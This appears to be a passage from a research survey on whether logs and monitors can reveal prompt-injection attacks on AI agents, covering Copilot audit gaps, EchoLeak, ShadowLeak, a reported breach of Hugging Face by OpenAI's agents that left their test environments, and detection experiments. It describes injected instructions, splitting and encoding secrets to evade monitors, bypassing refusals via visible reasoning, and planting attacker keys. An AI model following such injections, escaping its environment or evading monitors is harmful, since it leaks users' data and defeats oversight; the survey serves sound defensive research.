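Researchers examining an agent on a test machine know what it did, so they can tell when a trace is missing. A company with an agent in daily use usually has only the log. It finds out the log is incomplete if somebody happens to compare it with something else, as happened in 2025 with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

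### The files missing from Copilot's audit log

When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the customer's audit log should gain an entry that names the file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that some entries did not name the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says he found the problem by accident, while trying to generate log entries to test a feature his company was developing.

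Any user could also trigger the fault on purpose. If the user asked Copilot to summarize a file and leave out the link to it, Copilot supplied the summary, but the log did not show which file it had read. This worked on any file the user had permission to open. The fault gave nobody new access, but it could hide an employee's use of existing access, for instance to collect documents before leaving for a competitor.

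Accounts differ slightly on what remained in the log. Korman calls the log empty, heise's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event that did not name the file. If an entry did remain, an investigator would have seen what looked like a conversation that used no files, such as a question about general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues' lemma applies because two different histories could have produced the same record.

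The fault would also have hampered an investigation of the supplier attack on a Copilot user, because the list of files could have been blank by chance.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury tells the Black Hat security conference that attackers can take data out through Copilot without producing logs |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the fault and reports it to Microsoft |
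| 7 July | Microsoft marks the report as "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Copilot's behaviour changes, although the report's status does not |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells Korman to expect a full fix on 17 August and allows publication from 18 August |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells Korman that it does not plan to disclose the fault |
| 17 August | Microsoft's date for the full fix |
| 22 August | Office 365 IT Pros publishes a test in which the log names the files correctly |

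Bargury is a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded the security company Zenity. Zenity's abstract for the talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), said it would show how to take data out "without generating logs". Schwartz's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (2024) reported the claim on the day of the talk, along with Bargury's remark that Microsoft's red team knew about the presentations. Schwartz does not describe the mechanism, so the claim that Bargury had found and disclosed the same fault is Korman's judgement. If Korman is right, customers' logs could have been missing file names for at least a year.

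Microsoft's reasons for staying silent are known mainly from the messages Korman quotes. Korman asked for a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft first replied that it issues CVEs when customers need to act, and that it would install this fix for them. According to heise, that contradicted Microsoft's promise a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. Microsoft then said it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that the second explanation fits Microsoft's policy, but thinks the policy is wrong.

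Korman has the better argument on notification. Customers needed to know that their audit log might be incomplete, even though they had no software to update. Some of them rely on that log to investigate leaks, comply with health-privacy law or provide evidence in court. Microsoft has published a CVE for at least one later Copilot flaw that required no action from customers. The stated purpose of that entry, *CVE-2026-42824*, is "to provide further transparency".

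The fix did not settle what to do about older log entries. Korman warns that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have an incomplete log, and heise concludes that some accesses are no longer traceable. Other records might fill part of the gap. Office 365 IT Pros found a list of files in the compliance records that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes, and pointed to a separate interface for retrieving Copilot conversations. But it ran that test after the fix, so the test does not show what those records contained while the fault was active. An investigator could also search stored conversations for answers that clearly summarise a document when the log lists none, but only someone who already doubted the log would think of doing so.

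### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

A missing file name affects the record of what an agent read, but an attacker may instead change the agent itself, including whether it keeps records at all. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports a logging fault that made this possible in Microsoft's tool for building custom agents.

Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative changes that its audit log records by default. In August 2025, Knowles and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog created a test agent and made several of the listed changes. After 30 minutes, the log contained two kinds of event related to Copilot Studio. They waited 24 hours in case the others were late, but four of the documented events still had not appeared.

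| Change missing from the log | What an attacker could have done | Logging after the first fix |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Opened the agent to anonymous users | Worked in October 2025, then became inconsistent |
| Settings for App Insights, which can log conversations | Turned off conversation logging | Worked in October 2025, then became inconsistent |
| Sharing | Given other employees access to the agent | Restored |
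| Publishing | Put a changed version of the agent into use | Restored |

An attacker would have needed editing rights on the agent. They could then have opened it to anonymous users, switched off conversation logging, published the new version and questioned the agent from outside the company to extract its data. Copilot's interaction records would not have captured these conversations, because Microsoft creates them only for signed-in users. The security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations. It might still have identified suspects from records of who had signed in to Copilot Studio and made general calls to the service.

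Knowles does not report that anyone exploited the fault. Datadog sells monitoring, including alerts for this kind of tampering, but Microsoft also reproduced the fault and rated it "important", so the evidence does not come only from Datadog.

Microsoft restored all four events by 5 October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the fix ten days later. In mid-November, Datadog tested again and found that two of the events were no longer being logged. Microsoft developed another fix for January, after which one of the two sometimes appeared in the logs. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

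A company that checked its logging in October would therefore have been reassured too soon. The two unreliable events are also the ones Knowles recommends searching for to catch tampering. An alert on them is worth having, but the settings may have changed even if it does not fire. A more dependable check would be to change a test agent's settings every week and confirm that each change reaches the log.

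### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak: where the data left

Two other cases from 2025 resemble the supplier attack more closely. In each, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make an assistant send private data to an outsider. The assistants sent the data from different places, which determined who could have recorded the leak.

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack that needed only one email and got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its removal of suspicious links. The injection flag in Copilot's audit record would presumably have been blank.

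The data left through the user's own software. In the general form of this attack, the assistant puts private data into a web address in its answer, and the data reaches the attacker when something opens that address. The user has to click a link, but software may load an image automatically when it displays the answer. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says this form of attack has appeared in a dozen products.

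ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which the user had connected a Gmail account and asked for research on the day's emails. The agent read the attacker's email along with the others, then opened a URL containing an employee's name and home address. It opened the URL with its own browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

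| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data left | The user's device, when it displayed the answer | OpenAI's servers |
| Who could log the outgoing request | The user's company, through its web gateway or device monitoring | OpenAI |
| Limits on the destination | Products often allow images only from approved domains | Radware found no comparable limit |
| Reported to the vendor | January 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
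| Fixed | May 2025 | Early August 2025 |

In the ShadowLeak test, a company could have logged every connection from its computers and still had no record of the leak. A log from the mail service might have shown ChatGPT reading the inbox, but the user had asked it to do that.

The agent encoded the personal details before sending them, so a search of the outgoing requests in OpenAI's own logs for the employee's name would have found nothing. An investigator trying to connect an input to an action by matching text would first have to decode the request.

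When the agent refused the researchers' first attempts, they used the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to work out how to get past its checks. The final version of their attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. An investigator would also want a record of that reasoning, but showing it to users can help attackers.

Radware and Aim Labs found these flaws by attacking the products, so their demonstrations prove that such leaks were possible but not that criminals had used them. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild. That may well be true, but how reassuring it is depends on which records Microsoft searched. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak after Radware reported it, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*, but did not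 tell Radware at the time and marked the flaw as resolved a month later.

### A breach that the logs did reveal

In July 2026, logs exposed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, using many short-lived computing environments.

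Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals flagged the breach. The company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened. The agents produced a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face had the records, but when it first tried to analyze them with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

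Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the log, and when it published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had broken into Hugging Face in order to solve evaluation tasks. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July, but it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later, four days after Hugging Face had publicly described the intrusion.

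Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May, before the July weekend.

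The case is good evidence that security teams can use logs to detect and reconstruct an attack by AI agents, though Hugging Face is describing its own success. It is weaker evidence for attacks that use injected instructions. The agents ran unauthorised code, took credentials and moved between machines, all of which security teams have long watched for. The assistant in the supplier example sends an email that its account has permission to send, so there may be no comparable signals to combine.

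### Who found the failures

Apart from Hugging Face, the people who found these failures already knew what the log should have contained, while an ordinary customer would have had only the log. Korman had just made the request that was missing from the log, Knowles had Microsoft's list of events, and the researchers behind EchoLeak and ShadowLeak had designed the attacks.

Companies that run their own agents may find a logging gap only when something visibly breaks. Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a November incident at a company running agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. When something went wrong, the audit log did not show who had done what, or why. Kubo traced the problem to its own audit settings, so it could fix the gap itself. If the agent had copied data without breaking anything, the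 company might not have investigated.

This bias affects any collection of cases, because an attack that nobody noticed cannot appear in one. Counting published incidents therefore does not show how common such attacks are or what share of them logs reveal. The count can also be too high, since several listings may repeat one source. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Copilot audit fault, *Incident 1218*, has only one report attached, which is Korman's own post.

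Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, says the hackers who stole $6.3 billion from it used an internal AI tool, along with a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The case shows that attacks using companies' AI tools happen outside researchers' demonstrations, but it does not show that gaps in the logs helped the thieves.

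### What the surveys measured

A good survey could measure what share of organisations can reconstruct what their agents did, which case reports cannot do. Several surveys from 2026 cover closely related questions. The figures below come from Palmer (2026), *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, for Splunk; Stojan (2026), *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, for Arkose Labs and the Cloud Security Alliance; and Markovic (2026), *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, for AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

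| Study | Who paid for it | Sample | Most relevant finding, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk, *State of Observability*, October 2026 | Cisco, which owns Splunk and sells monitoring | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | 38% say their organisation has no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI |
| Arkose Labs, February 2026 | Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud | 300 enterprise leaders | 26% are very confident they could prove that an agent caused an incident |
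| Cloud Security Alliance, research note, June 2026 | Vendors sponsored the surveys it combines | Several surveys with different methods | 68% cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in logs |
| AWS, *Reimagine 2026*, reported in September 2026 | AWS | Interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations | Slow approval leads some teams to stop asking permission for AI projects |

The Arkose figure comes closest to measuring reconstruction. With 300 respondents, sampling error alone would be about five percentage points either way if Arkose had chosen them at random. The meaning of their answers is more uncertain. Stojan does not give the wording of the question, and the 26% leaves out anyone who was only fairly confident. Confidence is also a poor substitute for a test, since a leader who has never tried to investigate an agent may not know which records are missing. A company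 could also prove that its agent sent an email without being able to show which web page prompted it.

Arkose also has an interest in alarming results, because it sells protection against security and fraud incidents caused by AI agents. In the same survey, 97% of the leaders expected a serious incident of this kind within a year.

Splunk's survey is much larger but less directly relevant. In it, 42% of respondents said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was in charge of it. This could explain why nobody looks at a log, but not what the log contains. Splunk also found that 58% thought their organisation could effectively monitor for hallucinations (false statements by a model). Such monitoring would probably miss the supplier attack, because the final answer contained no false statement.

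The Cloud Security Alliance's 68% figure should be read with the most caution, because the industry group describes its note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and Stojan warns that the surveys behind it used different methods. Other figures in the note suggest a cause. It reports that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. An auditor could not tell whether a person or the agent was using such an account, as with the fourth email in Zhao and colleagues' example.

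AWS researchers spent nine months interviewing executives about governance rather than surveying logging, and such interviews are better for finding explanations than for estimating percentages. One relevant explanation is that some teams go ahead without approval if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. Stojan also cites a survey of American and British employees, commissioned by the security company BlackFog, in which 49% used AI tools that their employer had not approved. Managers cannot report on the logs of agents they do not know about, so even honest answers may overstate how much a company records.

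None of these figures shows how many organisations store the prompts and tool arguments an investigator would need. Surveyors would learn more from a practical test than from another question about confidence. They could pick one email an agent sent two months ago and ask the company to produce the text the model had read before sending it.

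## Detection experiments: which signals reveal an injected instruction

Experiments, unlike surveys and incident reports, can show how often monitoring misses an attack. Researchers who plant the instructions can count the attacks that a signal missed and the harmless runs that it flagged. The main signals to test are the agent's answers and network traffic, its tool-call log, the model's internal activations, and labels that show where each piece of text came from.

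### Final answers and network traffic

In the *Silent Egress* experiment, Lan and colleagues ran the attacker's server themselves. They counted a run as a leak if the server received a request from the agent, whatever the agent then told the user. They could therefore reliably tell which attacks had worked, even though the agent's final answers usually looked harmless.

The hidden instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text, and some pages were behind a redirect. The server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs with these pages and in none of the 120 further runs with harmless pages, so in this test a request always meant that an injection had worked.

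A company cannot detect injected instructions by watching for contact with the attacker's server, because it doesn't know the server's address in advance and its agents contact many other servers for legitimate reasons. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in the 120 clean runs, but those runs don't measure how many false alarms a check on ordinary traffic would raise.

A company can check each request for an unapproved destination or for text that looks secret. Lan and colleagues tested several such checks, and some warnings in the prompt, on a version of the attack that otherwise always succeeded. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

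| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Search for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Search for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

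The agent tried to send the data every time, and the list of approved domains blocked every request. But Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker domain that was clearly not on the list, and a real attacker might send the data through an approved site. The test of the rules against suspicious addresses was even easier, because they block any path containing the word "collect", which appears in the path in the paper's own example of an attack.

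The last two rows are puzzling because both searches run only after the model tries to send a request, so they should not affect how often it tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings when a monitor was active, but they describe no way for the model to have detected the monitor. A difference in how the test counted attempts seems at least as likely.

Checking requests one at a time can also miss a secret that is sent in pieces. In half of the 480 runs, the injected instruction told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send them separately. A fragment such as "SECR" could pass for routine usage data, and the attacker can join the pieces later. Splitting reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data from 97% to 26%. It also made the attack less reliable, with the agent contacting the server in about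 77% of runs instead of 99%.

Lan and colleagues report sensitive data anywhere in the first three requests in only 16% of the split runs, which cannot be right if the first request alone contained some in 26%. The exact leak figures therefore need some caution, but the weakness is real. To catch a split secret, a monitor has to combine requests from the same run, which requires a shared identifier and a record of earlier requests.

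In the supplier example, the check would have to look at the emails' recipients. A list of approved network destinations would not help, because both emails go to the company's usual mail service.

The leak rate of about 0.89 is also unusually high. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion in *Silent Egress*. These models carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs with one common attack format. It also cites research showing that frontier models are more robust but remain vulnerable, especially to attackers who adapt. Lan and colleagues argued that more capable models might be easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The later results do not support that as a general rule, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

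If models become more robust and fewer attacks succeed, a larger share of a monitor's alerts will come from runs in which nothing went wrong, so monitoring does not become easier.

### The order of tool calls

In the delayed version of the supplier attack, the assistant looks up a false note in its memory and then emails the prices. If it uses a tool for the lookup, the log will contain a memory call followed by an email. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested whether this pattern could reveal an attack.

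Leong used 2,520 runs from nine open models. In each run, the agent had read a document in an earlier session that was meant to plant a rule in its memory, and the attack succeeded in 1,919 runs. The detector used 19 features of the tool-call log from the final session, such as how often the agent called each tool, which tool it called first and whether it looked up a memory before sending an email. It did not use the emails' text or recipients.

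The detector scored 0.99 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing would score 0.5. However, the test used failed attacks as its harmless cases. A single rule that flagged any session with a memory lookup before an email did almost as well, catching 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks and flagging 40 of the 601 failed ones.

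The score was misleading for two reasons. The 2,520 runs contained only 22 different combinations of the 19 features, so almost every test run had the same feature values as a run in the training data. A table listing the usual outcome for each combination scored as well as the trained detector. The larger problem was that the data lacked ordinary sessions, so the test showed that the detector could distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, but not whether it could distinguish attacks from normal work.

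The detector could not distinguish harmless sessions from attacks. Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions on 13 models, in which the agent had to email a status update using stored facts. The detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when looking up memories was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. It flagged every session in which the agent looked up a memory before sending an email, and no others. An assistant that looks up a deadline and then emails a colleague leaves the same log as one that retrieves an attacker's address and sends an email to it.

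False alarms also depended on the model. Some models never looked anything up before emailing, so they never triggered the detector, while others triggered it in 76% to 100% of sessions. An application that rarely uses memory would have fewer false alarms than this test produced.

The pattern can appear even when an attack fails. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each produced it in all 20 of their attacked runs, but neither emailed the attacker in any of them.

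An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first filter, followed by a check for recipients outside the company. Leong tested that combination on legitimate tasks that involved writing to clients, vendors and auditors. Of the 129 emails the agents sent, the two checks together flagged 58, or 45%. Leong then withdrew the recommendation, along with an evaluation on frontier models whose figures could not be regenerated from the released files.

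The pattern is still useful in investigations. When the planted rule was available only through a logged memory tool, all 289 successful attacks across eight test conditions included a lookup before the harmful action. In such a system, an investigator looking for this kind of attack could rule out sessions without a lookup.

That reasoning fails if the harness inserts memories into the prompt itself, as OpenClaw does with its curated memory file. In one comparison on GPT-4.1, retrieval of the planted text appeared in the log for all 80 successful attacks that used a search tool, but for none of the 141 in which the harness supplied the text. A harness can make its own memory reads visible in the log by recording them as spans, which OpenTelemetry's conventions support.

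A detector can miss attacks because a tool's name has changed. Leong's detector was trained on logs in which the memory tool was called "recall_fact". When the tool was called "memory_search", the detector caught none of 38 successful attacks on GPT-4.1. After Leong mapped the new name to the old one, it caught 33.

### The model's internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It can check whether the model has just read an injected instruction, before the model has requested any email. It adds little computation because the model already produces the activations. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Customers of a hosted model generally cannot see its activations, so only the provider, or a company that runs an open model, can use a probe.

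Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. They collected about 23,000 runs from each of six models. Researchers usually train a probe to distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. But the two kinds of moments also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

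Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of its texts. The classifier had no access to the model or the content of the texts, but it still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 AUROC on the usual test, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

They then built harder cases by changing only what the agent read at the moment of attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a run without the injection. A "look-alike" is formatted like an attack but contains a harmless notice, such as a change of meeting time. For each type of case, the table shows the median share that the probes flagged across the six models. The improved probe's training data included clean twins and look-alikes.

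| What the agent read | Standard probe, familiar applications | Improved probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Improved probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in plain text (should be flagged) | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

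The standard probe ranked real attacks above their clean counterparts with an AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, but it reacted just as readily to harmless text that looked like an instruction. For example, it would probably flag a request on the supplier's page for customers to send purchase orders to a certain address.

The extra training data removed most of these false alarms but made the probe miss many plain-text attacks in new applications. This trade-off depends on the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath also set thresholds to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the improved probe then caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gain came from a different classifier rather than the new data. In new applications, the medians were 82% for the improved probe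 and 80% for the standard one.

A filter that read only the text of the tool output learned a similar shortcut. With the usual training data, it flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications, so the problem comes from the data and isn't specific to activations. Any detector trained only on attacked runs could have it.

These results may still be optimistic. AgentDojo uses the same bank account or email address in many of its attacks, so a probe tested on an application it was trained on may partly be detecting those details. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who write their text to fool the probe.

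### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its practical effect depends on how common attacks are. If *a* is the share of runs that contain an attack, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the share of harmless runs flagged, then

*share of alerts that are real = (d × a) / (d × a + f × (1 − a))*

As an illustration, suppose that one run in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a detector catches 97% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless runs. These are not measured rates for any product. Out of a million runs:

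| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attack | 100 | 97 |
| Harmless runs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 97 of the 10,096 alerts are real, or about 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless run in 10,000. Even with their strictest thresholds, Kale and Vishwanath aimed for a false-alarm rate a hundred times higher. Leong calculates that even if one session in a hundred contained an attack, fewer than 4% of the tool-call detector's alerts would be real at its lowest overall false-alarm rate.

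A probe checks each tool output, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of outputs in a run. If a harmless run has 100 outputs and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the run has about a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

Companies therefore often use a fast detector to decide which cases need a slower check, for example by a second language model. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs would need the slower check if 1% of them carried an attack. In familiar applications, the standard probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the slower check, and the improved probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the improved one.

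In the illustration, a second check with the same error rates would raise the share of alerts that are real from 1% to about 48%, but only if the two checks made their mistakes independently. They may not, because two detectors that both react to instruction-like text will tend to flag the same harmless pages.

An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response uses few resources. In the illustration, a company that kept full traces only of flagged runs would store about 1% of its traces and preserve the evidence for 97% of the attacks. It would not have to interrupt anyone or decide immediately which alerts were real.

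### Labels that follow the data

Detectors estimate whether a text is malicious. Information-flow control tracks where text came from and restricts what can happen after the model has read it. Wang and colleagues contrast such defences, which track how untrusted data spreads, with observability tools, which record events.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data with its integrity, meaning whether it is trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality, meaning who may read it. When the harness combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it.

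In the basic design, anything the model writes gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because the harness cannot determine which parts the model used. This method works without the missing Trigger edge, but the label shows only that the supplier's page could have caused an email.

For the supplier example, a company might assign these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
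| The buyer's message | Trusted | Anyone |
| Price notes from memory | Trusted | Company staff |
| The supplier's page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The prompt containing all three | Untrusted | Company staff |
| Both emails the model requests | Untrusted | Company staff |

Before running a tool, the harness checks these labels against a policy. A confidentiality policy allows an email only if every recipient may read its contents, so it would allow the email to the colleague and block the one to the outside address. Splitting or encoding the prices would not change the result, because the harness checks the label and not the text.

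An integrity policy allows an important action only if all the data behind it was trusted. This policy would block both emails, including the one the buyer wanted. Using only the confidentiality policy is more convenient, but it would not stop an instruction to send the colleague false bank details, because the colleague is allowed to read the message and no secret would leak.

FIDES reduces this conflict by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt. When the assistant fetches the page, the harness stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model then calls a second, isolated model with no tools to summarise the text. The harness stores the summary in another variable, and the main model sends a request to email that variable's contents to the colleague.

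The main model never reads the hidden sentence, so the sentence cannot make it request a second email. The sentence could still make the isolated model write a bad summary. The policy can leave that risk in place by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the email body. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), another system, CaMeL, keeps untrusted data away from the planning model in the same way.

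Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the page. If the buyer says "email my manager if the supplier has raised its prices", the main model needs to know whether the prices have gone up. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. An attacker could then change the answer, which might be serious, but could not pass a new instruction to the main model.

### What labels stopped and what they cost

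Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. FIDES reduced this to 21 even with its policy checks off, and to zero with them on. The checks also stopped every attack when applied to the ordinary agent.

The zero depends partly on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. They also did not count some actions that their policies allowed, such as Slack messages without links, even if an attacker had asked for them. The test shows that the policies work when the labels are right. A company would have to decide which sources to trust without a list of the attacks, and the test did not measure how often it would decide correctly.

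The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Once an ordinary agent reads one untrusted message, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted too. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity policy is meant to prevent. FIDES also failed some tasks because GPT-4o confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

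*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the command line, so that labels also spread to the files an agent saves. The system runs each command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and adds the labels of all these inputs to the label the agent already had. It then stores the combined label with every file the command changes. In the delayed supplier attack, a false note saved to a labelled file would still be marked as untrusted when the assistant opened it a week later. Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records attach similar labels to memory entries.

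FLOWSH has to overestimate which inputs influenced which outputs. It counts opening a file as reading all of it, and gives each output the labels of every input to the command. A file read at the end of a command therefore affects the labels of files the command wrote earlier. Each website also has a single label, so a GitHub page written by a colleague gets the same label as one written by a stranger.

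Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that had to request approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. FLOWSH needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task on office work and less than a twentieth as many on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. In a separate test without any approvals, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

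The number of permission requests matters because people tend to approve them. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code.

### If labels are wrong, forged or missing

An attacker who can change a label does not need to evade the policy. FLOWSH discards any labels that a command tries to write and stores its own. Programs outside the sandbox can still change the stored labels, because Kim and colleagues assume that the rest of the user's computer is safe. An intruder who controlled the machine could mark a malicious file as trusted.

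A label can also be wrong from the start. In Kim and colleagues' example settings, package repositories count as trusted sources, but an attacker might publish a malicious package in one. If the agent ran that package before reading anything untrusted, the package's commands would count as trusted, and the example policy lets trusted commands send confidential data to any address.

The effect of losing a label depends on the default. The example settings treat a file without a label as untrusted and readable only by the user, so a lost label leads to extra approval requests rather than a leak. Similarly, FLOWSH pauses a command if its record of file accesses is filling up. If it still misses an access, it assumes the command could have read any file.

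The example default for the agent itself is riskier, because FLOWSH treats the model's prompt as trusted and public if the harness does not supply a label for it. If the assistant read the supplier's page with a web tool that has no labels, and the hidden sentence then led it to run a command, FLOWSH would start that command as trusted. Kim and colleagues avoided this in their tests by building label tracking into the harness's own file and web tools. A company that added FLOWSH to an existing agent would have to do the same, or at least change the default.

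## Reconstruction experiments: tracing an attack back to its source

If nothing blocks the second email, the company may still learn of it later, for example when someone reviewing the mail log asks about the unfamiliar address. An investigator then has one suspicious action and a log that may cover months of ordinary requests. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the investigator's task into finding the injection source (here the supplier's page), the injection point (the log line where the page's text first reached the agent) and the attack chain (the malicious tool calls in order, without the legitimate ones).

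The chain matters because the action someone notices may not be the most harmful one. In the main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. An instruction on the release page makes the agent add the attacker's SSH key, a login credential, to the user's account. The agent then reads the user's email, verifies the account and clears its working memory, while continuing the upload. An investigator who looked only at the cleared memory would not know that the attacker still had a working key.

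### Three older approaches

One approach follows explicit dependencies, such as a value that appears in one tool's result and in a later tool's arguments. This would work for the supplier attack, because the outside address appears in both the page and the email. It fails for the GitHub attack, because two of the malicious calls, reading the inbox and clearing the memory, take no arguments and so contain nothing to match against earlier text.

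*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a richer graph of this kind, called Agent-BOM. One layer holds lasting components, such as models, tools and long-term memory, and another records what happens during a run, such as goals, reasoning and actions. An audit starts from a suspicious node, searches backwards for an untrusted origin and forwards for real damage, then applies a rule for the type of attack. In one of four case studies on OpenClaw, the attacker disguised a command to delete the workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to memory and ran it in a later session, and the graph connected the two sessions. The case studies show what such a graph can represent, but the paper gives no accuracy rates.

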